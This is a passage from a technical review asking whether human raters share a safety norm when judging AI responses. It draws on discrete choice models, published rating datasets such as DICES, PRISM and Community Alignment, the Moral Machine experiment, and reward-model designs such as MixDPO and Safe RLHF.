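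But few of them seem to have followed a fixed rule. In each of the three sets, about a fifth of the car commuters always chose the faster trip, but only 8% did so in all three. Most of the non-traders in that survey also said more than one attribute had been decisive. Killi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was strong preferences combined with attribute ranges that were too narrow, although they can't rule out shortcuts. The same could easily happen with raters. If the less safe response is never more than slightly better written, raters with only a moderate preference for safety may never have a reason to choose it.

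### Mixing decision rules

A latent-class logit can include a class of raters who follow a rule instead of weighing attributes. If the rule is never to pick the less safe response, the probability of a rater's whole sequence of choices, given membership in that class, is 1 if every choice obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. This represents a hard constraint exactly, which no finite weight on safety can do.

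*Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models* (Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly, 2011) tried this with 1,676 of the Danish drivers. It added two classes, one that always takes the cheaper route and one that always takes the faster. When the model gave all other drivers the same weights, the classes contained 13.3% and 5.8% of drivers, which was everyone whose choices fit the rules. When the other drivers' weights could vary, with lognormal distributions, the shares fell to 6.9% and 2.6%. So about half of the apparent rule-followers could have had strong preferences instead.

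Adding the rule classes also made the other drivers seem more alike, reducing the standard deviation of the value of an hour from 268 kroner to 126. Hess (2012), in *Rethinking heterogeneity*, points out that this drop is disproportionately large for such small classes. A few people who never trade can widen the whole distribution, because the model can explain their choices only with extreme weights. But the lower figure excludes the drivers in the rule classes, whose implied values are zero or infinite, so part of the variation now lies between the classes.

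The evidence for a separate rule was also fairly weak. Letting weights vary raised the log-likelihood by 1,565, and adding the two rule classes raised it by another 10. The second increase is statistically significant, but Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly accept that a different distribution of weights would have given different shares.

Their other three applications used surveys of British commuters and rail travellers. In one, people could judge fares and journey times against their current trip, an acceptable trip or an ideal trip. A model that allowed different people to use different reference points fitted much better than any model with a single reference point, and it put 59% of commuters in classes with a reference point.

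In another application, some people followed elimination by aspects, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. Someone using this rule picks an attribute, discards the options that fail on it, and repeats with another attribute until one option is left. A rater could apply a safety constraint this way, first discarding any response that contains instructions for a weapon and then choosing the best of the rest. In the last application, some people tried to minimise regret, judging each option by how much worse it was than the best alternative they would have to give up.

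| Rule | Share following it, others have equal weights | Share following it, others' weights vary |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheaper route | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Always the faster route | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| Minimising regret | 39.0% | 32.4% |

The researchers tried four versions of elimination by aspects, and the table shows the one that fitted best. The other three disappeared once weights could vary. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly tentatively conclude that some of what researchers call differences in taste may be differences in decision rules. The table supports the opposite warning at least as well: a model that doesn't let tastes vary enough will overestimate how many people follow rules.

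The pairs a rater saw matter more here than the number of choices the rater made. Suppose a model has one class of raters with a hard constraint and another with a harm weight of 5 and a style weight of 1. If a rater picks the safer response in eight pairs that match in style, the choices favour the constraint by a factor of only 1.06, because raters in the other class would almost always choose the same way. If the less safe response is four units better in style each time, choosing the safer response all eight times favours the constraint by a factor of 12.

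Strict rule classes also make no allowance for mistakes. If raters with a hard constraint click on the wrong response 2% of the time, about a third of them will do so at least once in 20 comparisons, and the model will then assign them zero probability of belonging to the constraint class. A developer should therefore include a small error rate in that class.

Kazagli and de Lapparent (2023), in *A discrete choice modeling framework of heterogenous decision rules*, try to separate people with a strong preference from people who don't weigh the options at all. Their model has three classes: ordinary traders, people with a strong preference for one mode of transport, and pure non-traders, for whom every other mode has a utility of minus infinity. The probability of being in the second class depends on how much better the preferred mode is than the others in each choice, while people in the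 third class ignore what is on offer. This distinction is sensible for travel, but it wouldn't isolate a safety norm, because a rater with a principled constraint and a rater using a lazy shortcut both ignore what is on offer and would both fall into the third class.

### Taboo trade-offs

Some people dislike a particular kind of trade without refusing it outright. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo if it exchanges something people regard as sacred, such as a human life, for something ordinary, such as money. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who would pay 20 euros to avoid an hour of travelling to see a friend and back, but would probably be offended if the friend offered to come to them instead for 20 euros.

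Chorus and colleagues were the first to build this aversion into a discrete choice model. They add a penalty to the usual weighted sum:

utility = weighted sum of attributes + τ × I.

The indicator I equals 1 if choosing the option means accepting less of the sacred attribute in return for more of the ordinary one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. It applies only to trades in that direction, since nobody objects to spending money to save a life. The penalty was significant and sizeable in an experiment designed to test for it.

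Suppose a rater has a harm weight of 2, a style weight of 1 and a penalty of −3 for giving up safety to get better style. When the less safe response is one unit worse on harm and better in style, this rater is as likely to choose it as a rater with a harm weight of 5, the same style weight and no penalty. But the two raters differ when the responses are close on harm. If the less safe response is a tenth of a unit worse on harm and one unit better in style, the rater with the penalty picks the safer response 90% of the time, and the other rater picks it 38% of the time.

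The penalty can also make a response less likely to be chosen when its style improves. When the two responses match in style, the rater with the penalty picks the one that is a unit safer 88% of the time. If the less safe response becomes slightly better in style, the trade becomes taboo and the figure rises to 99%. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar real case, in which offering people money to donate organs made them less willing to do so.

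Smeele and colleagues ran two experiments on Dutch health policy, one about health insurance and one about organ transplants, and found the aversion in both. In one experiment, the ordinary model's estimate of what people would pay to save another patient's life was about 3.5 times as high as the estimate from the model with a penalty. The ordinary model has no term for a dislike of the trade itself, so it includes that dislike in the value of each life. Only some classes of people had a significant penalty.

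Tolls may work in a similar way. In an Australian survey, 41% of commuters always chose the lowest toll. When Hess, Rose and Polak added a fixed penalty for any toll to their model of these choices, the estimated value of saving an hour in free-flowing traffic, measured against tolls, rose from about 10 to 17 Australian dollars. But in another Australian survey the same change lowered the estimate from 17 to 15, so a fixed penalty doesn't always move the estimate in the expected direction.

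A taboo can also depend on wording. Chorus and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which a fictional government spends less on cleaning up a hazardous waste site. The cut saves $100 million, but the clean-up then saves 200 lives instead of 400. Between 35% and 72% of people agreed with the decision, depending on how Tetlock presented it. Support was considerably higher when he told people that the government had concluded the decision was morally right. If raters' refusals change this easily, they are a poor basis for a rule that applies to every user.

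### Responses that raters never consider

A refusal may also mean that the rater never considered the alternative. Some raters might skim the first response, find it acceptable and never read the second. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) study the general problem in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. A choice shows only that a person prefers the chosen option to the others they considered, so it shows nothing about their preferences if they considered just one.

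Their method doesn't require knowing which options people considered, or why. It assumes only that everyone considered at least some minimum number, κ, which must be two or more. If there are D options, each person then chooses one of their own D − κ + 1 favourites, because at least κ − 1 of the options they considered must be worse. For any set K of options,

share of people who choose from K ≤ share who have at least one option in K among their D − κ + 1 favourites.

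Barseghyan and colleagues prove that a finite list of these inequalities captures everything the data can reveal about preferences under their assumptions.

The bounds can be very wide. Suppose raters see three responses, and 70% choose the safest, 25% the middle one and 5% the least safe. If every rater considered at least two, each chose their first or second favourite, so at most 30% like the safest response least. But the share who like it best could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because raters may not have read the response they would have preferred. Assuming a particular shape for the distribution of preferences would narrow the range, but the result would then depend on that assumption.

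With only two responses, the method requires that every rater considered both, or that the developer can put an upper limit on how often raters consider only one. Suppose the safer response wins 95% of the time. If each rater has at most a 10% chance of considering only one response, the safer response must have the higher utility in at least (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 94%, of choices. If that chance could be as high as 90%, the minimum falls to 50%.

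Car insurance shows how unconsidered options can look like extreme preferences. Households choose a deductible, the amount they pay themselves after an accident. Earlier studies had explained their choices with risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. Barseghyan and colleagues found that low risk aversion could explain the same choices if households didn't consider every deductible. For their model to fit, more than three-quarters of households must have overlooked some. Similarly, a developer could estimate an enormous harm weight because many raters never read the riskier response. Recording whether raters opened and read both responses would help more than a better model.

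### Designs that separate a constraint from a large weight

To test for a hard constraint, the developer has to make breaking it increasingly attractive. In the table below, one response is one unit safer and the other has better style, by an amount that varies. All three raters have a style weight of 1.

| Style advantage of the less safe response | Harm weight of 5 | Harm weight of 2, taboo penalty of −3 | Hard constraint, 1% slips |
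|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 11.9% | 1% |
| 2 units | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1% |
| 4 units | 26.9% | 26.9% | 1% |
| 6 units | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1% |
| 8 units | 95.3% | 95.3% | 1% |

The percentages are how often each rater picks the less safe response. If the advantage never exceeds two units, the first rater is hard to distinguish from the last. Even if the advantage is two units every time, the first rater has a 38% chance of never picking the less safe response in 20 choices. At six units, this rater would pick the safer response five times in a row only about once in 700 attempts.

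The developer can start with a modest advantage and raise it only for raters who refuse to trade, so that not every rater has to see the extreme pairs. The advantage at which a rater switches indicates roughly how large their harm weight is, and raters who never switch remain candidates for a constraint. Killi and colleagues cite several studies that went back to non-traders with larger compensation, and report that this can persuade more of them to trade. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly cite one of these studies, an experiment by Cairns and van der Pol, to support their doubt that a researcher could ever distinguish someone following a true rule from someone whose offer was too small.

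Wide ranges have drawbacks. Hess, Rose and Polak warn that very large incentives make a survey less realistic, and Killi and colleagues warn that they may make the choices harder and so encourage shortcuts. A wide range may also be hard to produce, because good prose alone probably won't make instructions for a weapon eight units better than a polite refusal. The developer may have to vary how completely each response answers the question. Even a refusal at the top of the range gives only a lower bound on the rater's harm weight, because a rater with a weight of 20 would also refuse everything in the table.

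Pairs in which neither response breaks the rule can help identify raters' shortcuts. A rater with a principled constraint should weigh style and accuracy normally in such pairs. A rater who rejects anything containing alarming words will also reject a harmless account of how the atomic bomb was developed. The developer should also vary the level of harm, because a constraint may apply only above a threshold. Killi and colleagues mention a transport model of this kind, in which people first ruled out options that failed on certain attributes and then made trade-offs among the rest. Accident risk mattered most at the first stage, and travel time and tolls at the second.

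Killi and colleagues also suggest dividing people into groups that see different versions of the survey. One group of raters could see a wider range of style, and another could see simpler responses. If the wider range reduces refusals, many of the refusals came from large but finite weights. If the simpler responses reduce them, shortcuts probably caused them. Refusals that remain in both groups are better evidence of a constraint, especially if they also persist after a change in wording like Tetlock's.

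## How much do people agree in actual safety ratings?

In published datasets, people often disagree about whether a particular response is unsafe. Much of this disagreement seems to arise because some people are stricter than others about everything. The datasets contain much less evidence that anyone consistently prefers more harmful responses, although few of them could be used to identify such people.

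### Strict and lenient raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more judgements per conversation than usual. In the conversations, people tried to provoke an early chatbot into saying something undesirable. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, about 60% of the remaining 36,400 judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

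*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a person proposes looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Black raters called it unsafe more often than White raters did (70% versus 36%).

Homan and colleagues then modelled 101,286 judgements by 252 raters. Their model gives each conversation a level of risk and each rater a level of strictness, and adds random noise. Their estimates imply that differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variation, differences in strictness for 28%, and noise for the other 40%. The noise includes both carelessness and sincere disagreements about particular conversations, because the model can't separate them unless raters answer the same question more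 than once.

Whether a conversation is rated unsafe depends almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. For a conversation of average risk, the estimates imply that an average rater says "unsafe" 17% of the time, a rater one standard deviation stricter says it 45% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient says it 4% of the time.

A rater's strictness matters if a developer has to decide which responses to block. But it doesn't affect comparisons between responses, for the same reason that adding 5 to every score changes no choice. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about whether two responses are unsafe and still agree on which is worse.

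The closest equivalent of a harm weight in these data is how much more readily a rater says "unsafe" as harm increases. Experts had classed 656 of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. In one version of their model, Homan and colleagues gave each rater a separate slope on this severity scale, much as in a random-coefficient logit. The average slope was about 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between raters. If the slopes are normally distributed, only about 0.2% of raters have a negative one. If the distribution can have any shape, Cantelli's inequality allows up to 10%.

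This is the most direct evidence in any of these datasets that raters share the same sign on harm, but it calls for caution because the researchers removed 31 raters as unreliable before fitting the model. They flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or were unusually fast or slow, and then checked the flagged raters by hand. A consistent dissenter could easily have been among those removed. The 31 made up 11% of the full pool, which is enough to change any claim about all raters. The DICES release includes the raters it flagged, so someone could repeat the analysis with them.

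The other problem is the severity scale. Among White raters, the comparison group in the fullest model, nearly all of the increase in "unsafe" judgements came between benign and debatable conversations, with little difference among debatable, moderate and extreme ones. The slope therefore mostly shows that raters can tell benign conversations from the rest.

Demographic differences explained the ratings less well than individual differences did. Letting each rater have their own slope improved the model's expected predictive log-likelihood by 39, while letting race interact with gender, age, education and severity improved it by only 6. The largest group difference was for Indigenous raters, whose chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, but there were only ten of them.

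Experts were stricter than ordinary raters. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label and the majority vote differed on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A difference in strictness would produce this lopsided pattern, whereas groups with conflicting ideas of harm would probably disagree in both directions.

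### Harm in images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected a newer dataset called DIVE by asking 637 raters to judge 1,000 prompts together with the images models generated from them. Between 20 and 30 raters judged each one on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", and they could also answer "unsure". Agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

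That is low, but the researchers had looked for contentious images. Each image already had six safety labels, and they first took those where three of the six were "unsafe". We therefore can't infer from the 0.24 how often people disagree about images in general.

Differences between demographic groups were real but small. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean that neither tends to score higher. The chance was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. A developer who knew only a rater's gender, age or ethnicity would therefore know rather little about their judgements.

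The question's wording also affected the gaps, which shrank to 52% for gender and 53% for ethnicity when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image. That question is arguably closer to a safety norm for a product with many users, so a developer who asks only what bothers raters personally may underestimate how much they agree.

Ethnic groups disagreed most about bias. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would pass. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 such images out of the 450 about bias. A developer would be wise to test for a shared norm separately for each kind of harm.

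### Disputes that only look like disputes about safety

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of responses on which raters disagreed. They sorted the causes into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors, and argued that much of the disagreement was more than noise. Only refusals are obviously connected to safety, and raters can disagree about a refusal without disagreeing about harm.

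As with a preachy tone, raters who care equally about harm can seem to have opposite views on safety if half of them strongly dislike refusals and the safer response is always the refusal. Researchers could check for this with pairs in which neither response is a refusal, because both halves would favour the safer response.

People seem to dislike refusals. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 to write their own prompts and score responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Refusals lowered the scores significantly, and by more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." But refusals and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

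Before people used a model, PRISM also asked what they wanted from one. Harmlessness was a common theme in the instructions they wrote for an ideal model. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, rating each 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, but their ratings for value alignment averaged only 54 and varied widely. These general statements were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing a response, so asking raters whether they care about safety can't replace observing their choices.

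PRISM also provides little evidence about serious harm. Kirk and colleagues found that only 0.06% of the dataset was toxic. Comparisons between equally safe responses contain no information about harm weights, so most of the dataset probably can't help estimate them.

The way researchers combine answers can also create apparent disagreement. In the smaller part of DICES, raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall judgement "unsafe". The questions covered political affiliation and product endorsements as well as dangerous content, so two raters who agree about danger can still give opposite overall judgements. Mistakes also accumulate across the 16 questions, so a rater who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time will call 15% of safe conversations unsafe if the mistakes are independent.

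### What can each dataset recover?

The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to the design that the identification theorems require. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 choices, each among four responses, by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten raters judged the same set of responses.

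According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt had one rater, and the data don't show which comparisons came from the same rater. *MixDPO* notes that the dataset has no demographic or group labels and uses it as an example of relatively uniform preferences, but missing labels are not evidence that raters agreed. Anthropic does provide identifiers in a separate set of transcripts in which people attacked a model to make it misbehave, but these identify the attackers and don't help to group the comparisons by rater.

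The table shows which features each dataset has. With rater identities and several judgements per rater, researchers can link the choices each person made. Repeated questions separate noise from lasting disagreement, and a third option or an abstain button can separate dissenters from careless or indifferent raters.

| Dataset | Rater identities | Typical judgements per rater | Planned repeats | Options shown together | Tie or abstention |
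|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 990 conversations | Yes | About 420 | No | One conversation | "Unsure" |
| DICES, 350 conversations | Yes | 350 | No | One conversation | "Unsure" |
| DIVE | Yes | About 50 | No | One image | "Unsure" |
| PRISM | Yes | 19 | No | Up to four, then two | Equal scores possible |
| Community Alignment | Yes | 67 | No | Four | No |
| Anthropic HH comparisons | No | Unknown | No | Two | No |

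None of them was designed to have the same rater answer the same question twice, but DICES may contain some repeats by accident. Raters judged its 990 conversations in two rounds, and Homan and colleagues mention that 13 people took part in both. If the researchers assigned conversations at random, there would be about 1,500 cases where one of these people judged the same conversation twice. Their answers would give a first estimate of how much of the 40% noise is real inconsistency, though 13 people are too few to represent a population.

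The datasets also differ in how raters get their prompts. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, and their choices were related to who they were. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender more often than men did. A rater's weights may therefore be related to the responses they see, which would break an assumption of the theorems. Community Alignment avoids this problem for the fixed prompts that open some of its conversations, although raters wrote all the later prompts. In the smaller part of DICES, every rater judged every conversation.

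Community Alignment has the right structure, but its designers were studying cultural values and did not deliberately vary harm. They had found that language models give very similar answers to everyday prompts. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Fine-tuning on the usual kind of responses hardly moved models towards any of the values tested, even though the judge choosing among them had consistent preferences.

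The same thing could easily happen with safety. Current models rarely give dangerous answers to ordinary prompts, so raters who compare their responses may appear to agree about harm only because they rarely see any. To measure a safety norm, a developer would need to deliberately include responses at several levels of harm and record a harm score for each.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a much larger experiment on moral choices, has some of the same limitations. Its website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Across most of the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength. For example, people in a cluster of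 countries that included Japan and Taiwan had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.

The national average weights appear to have the same sign but different sizes. However, the average can be positive in every country even if many people in each have a negative weight.

Richard Kim and colleagues also modelled individuals in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). In their hierarchical model, each person has weights on abstract moral features, and these weights vary around a norm for the person's group. The model is closely related to the random-coefficient logit, and its estimates for people with unusual views are also pulled towards the group's norm.

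A recent reanalysis suggests that people disagree in ways the averages don't show. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to human choices about which of two characters to sacrifice. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. A second component, with 26%, roughly reverses this and favors saving doctors and executives. The last 15% follows neither pattern. Google's Gemma 4 31B model had a single ordering that resembled the largest human one, so a developer who compared it only with the human majority would have missed the other two human components.

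These percentages are shares of comparisons, not people, because the model draws a new component for each comparison. One person could protect children in one dilemma and doctors in the next. The two largest components are also nearly opposites, which is the hardest case for anonymous pairs. If they were exact opposites, a mix of 33% of choices following the first ordering, 15% following the third and 52% made at random would produce the same win rates. The real components aren't exact opposites, and Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components from data simulated with their own model. But they acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the components and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

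Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more basic objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). The Moral Machine forced people to choose whom to spare, so they could not choose equal treatment, which may be the most widely shared rule. When Bigman and Gray also let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, most chose that option for characteristics such as age, gender and social status.

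Suppose 80% of people want equal treatment but, when forced to choose, spare the younger person 60% of the time. If the other 20% always spare the younger person, the younger person is spared in 68% of all choices. This looks like a broad preference for the young, although 80% of people would reject it as a rule. A safety dataset without a tie option could mislead a developer in the same way.

### Hostile raters or dissenters?

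Some raters give wrong answers on purpose. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tried to correct for them with latent class analysis, a relative of the latent-class logit. The analysis groups chatbot utterances, rather than raters, into two classes, and each rater has a separate probability of labelling an utterance "safe" in each class.

Suppose a user labels 91% of the utterances in cluster A as safe, and 14% of those in cluster B. The user is honest if A is the safe cluster and a troll if B is. The labels fit both readings equally well, because swapping the clusters' names turns every honest user into a troll and vice versa. Ilagan therefore has to assume that the larger cluster is the safe one.

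With that assumption, the method did well in simulations. Fifty simulated users labelled 200 real utterances, with five users labelling each one. Even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy, while a majority vote would have got most of them wrong. The method did much worse when the trolls clicked at random. This isn't surprising, since with 90% trolls about 58% of the utterances would have had no honest user among their five.

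Ilagan defends the assumption that the larger cluster is the safe one by arguing that any decent chatbot produces safe utterances more than half the time. This is reasonable for ordinary use but much less so for data collected by provoking a chatbot. For example, the smaller part of DICES drew equally on conversations previously labeled "safe" and "unsafe", so its larger cluster could easily be the unsafe one.

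The method also doesn't distinguish trolls from people who sincerely and consistently disagree. Ilagan argues that users who reliably give wrong answers are as useful as honest users once their labels are reversed. If some of them are sincere dissenters, reversing their labels counts their dissent as evidence for the norm they reject.

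## How should reward models use what can be recovered?

Reversing the labels of suspected trolls is one of several ways to act on disagreement between raters, and each relies on an assumption about how raters can differ. If a design doesn't allow for dissenters, it can't be used to protect them or to show that there are none.

### A range of scores for each response

One early design gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues called this distributional preference learning and tested it in 2023 on Anthropic's HH comparisons. Raters were asked to pick the more helpful response in half of these comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction for each comparison, so the data resemble choices from two kinds of rater.

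In the simpler version, each response's scores follow a normal distribution, and A beats B with probability

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large variance makes win rates change slowly. Suppose a response with a mean of 0 meets one rival with a mean of −2 and another with a mean of 2. If the combined standard deviation is 1, it beats them 98% and 2% of the time. If the combined standard deviation is 8, it beats them 60% and 40% of the time. With anonymous data, the estimated spread depends on the assumed shape and on treating the two scores as independent. Independence is a strong assumption, because the same rater judges both responses.

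Siththaranjan and colleagues then used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, to check how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so that a response scores well only if nearly all of its distribution is high.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
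|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows are for a version that spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. With normal distributions, the percentile rule reduced the rate from 30.5% to 20.3%. The method also detected that something was missing from the data. The responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the normal version was trained on each half of the data separately, but only 53% when it was trained on both together.

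This is good evidence that mixing two instructions makes a reward model easier to fool, but weaker evidence about raters who disagree, since the conflict came from the instructions. The percentile rule also works much like a veto. In the 70/30 example, where 70% of raters mildly prefer a risky response and 30% strongly reject it, the 1st percentile of the risky response's true distribution is −10, so the safe response wins. It would still win if only 2% of raters objected. But 2% of raters who hate long answers or refusals could block a response in the same way, so the rule can't separate a safety norm from a strong taste.

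### One ranking, held more or less firmly

*MixDPO* replaces the fixed strength of preference in direct preference optimization with a random strength β, which is always positive. The probability of choosing A over B is the average of Λ(β × (reward of A − reward of B)) over the distribution of β.

The method often helped. On PRISM, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the small model Pythia-2.8B's responses to a baseline's 51.1% of the time after ordinary training, 59.6% with lognormal strengths, and 62.3% with gamma-distributed strengths. A second small model gained about 3 points. On the HH comparisons, the lognormal version gained about 2 points with both models, but the gamma version lost 11 points with one and 17 with the other.

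None of these gains came from representing dissent. Because β is positive, every rater in the model is more likely to prefer the response with the higher reward. In the 70/30 example, *MixDPO* would rank the risky response first because that response wins 51% of the time. The paper acknowledges that it models how strongly raters respond to "a shared latent notion of quality", not their views of what quality is. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the logistic curve but, like *MixDPO*, keeps a single shared reward.

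*MixDPO* also draws a new strength for each comparison, not for each rater, so it doesn't use a rater's repeated choices. The learned strengths varied less on the HH data than on PRISM or Community Alignment, and the paper uses this variance to measure heterogeneity. The measure can't distinguish weak preferences from opposed ones. *MixDPO* could fit the win rates of population B, where a tenth of raters want less safe responses, by giving about a fifth of comparisons a strength close to zero.

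### A shared part and a personal part

Personalised reward models allow for raters wanting different things. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn one set of features for everyone and a separate set of weights for each person. *LoRe* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) have a similar structure. The latter recommends far more shared parameters than personal ones so that the model can adapt quickly to a new person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also models uncertainty about each person's weights, so that an estimate from a few choices isn't treated as exact.

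The most direct attempt to separate what raters share from what they don't is by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They write each rater's weights as

population weights + personal deviation,

and penalise the two parts separately. They fitted this to 200 raters from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. The model predicted about 67% of unseen choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new raters, adjusting the weights after five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than simply using the population weights. On PRISM, too, the personal part gave no reliable improvement.

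To check whether this null result came from a weak method, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences for two groups of raters in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find large, opposed differences in data of this size, though they note that PRISM could still contain weaker or differently encoded preferences.

We can't conclude from this that raters share a safety norm. The comparisons contain little serious harm, so they were unlikely to reveal disagreement about it. The population part is also closer to an average than to a norm that every rater holds. In population B, for example, the average harm weight is 1.6, so the dissenters' weight of −2 would appear as a deviation of −3.6. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population part with directions for eleven named concepts. After they removed what it had in common with the pretrained reward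 model, it still aligned with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not with safety.

Those concept directions came from example responses written by a language model, and they depended on which model wrote the examples. For repetition, the directions from two models' examples had a cosine of −0.25, so they pointed partly in opposite ways. A developer who uses model-written pairs to find a "harm" direction should check that a second model's pairs give the same one.

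Eldagla and colleagues also found an error that inflated the accuracies published for *LoRe*. Its code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify them without learning anyone's preferences. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. A developer who sees very accurate personalisation might first check for a similar error.

*LoRe* requires every rater's weights to be zero or positive. With a single shared feature, this makes all raters rank responses the same way. In simulated data with opposed tastes, *LoRe* did no better than chance (51%), while the model that also allowed negative weights reached 89%. For harm, a developer might want this restriction. If every shared feature scores the safer of two otherwise equal responses higher, no mixture with positive weights can reverse the order. Raters could then differ in how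 much they care about harm, but none could prefer the more harmful of the two responses. The developer would have imposed that shared preference, though, so a good fit wouldn't show that raters agree with it.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a reward model that adapts to a new rater from examples in its input, without retraining. They prove that comparisons alone can leave a permanent error, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times removes it. The error comes more from their simplified model, which predicts by applying one fixed linear map to a summary of the choices, than from the data. Enough varied choices do determine a rater's weights under the logit formula, as the earlier results on panel data show.

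### Giving safety its own component

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains two models on two sets of labels. A reward model learns which response is more helpful, and a cost model learns which is more harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the training problem as choosing the language model that maximises

average reward − penalty for moving away from the starting model,

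subject to average cost ≤ τ.

This has two advantages. A rater who finds the safer response preachy can say so in the helpfulness label without seeming to favour harm. And no gain in helpfulness can justify an average cost above the limit τ.

The limit applies to an average, however. A model with a cost of −1 on 99% of prompts and 50 on the remaining 1% has an average cost of −0.49, so it satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability, to allow for errors from limited data. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses rare disasters more directly. SafeDPO solves a version of the original problem without reinforcement learning.

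A limit also needs a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on pairs has to give one response a higher cost even when both are harmless. It reports that a Safe RLHF cost model scored two safe responses at 0.80 and 0.70, both on the unsafe side. Its own cost model, trained on responses individually labeled safe or unsafe, scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. These labels again depend on how strict each rater is, so the developer has to decide whose threshold to use.

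None of these methods shows that raters agree about harm. The cost model fits a single score to everyone's labels, so it can underrate a minority's strong objections, just as a single reward model can. A separate safety component is a sensible way to enforce a norm once the developer has chosen it.

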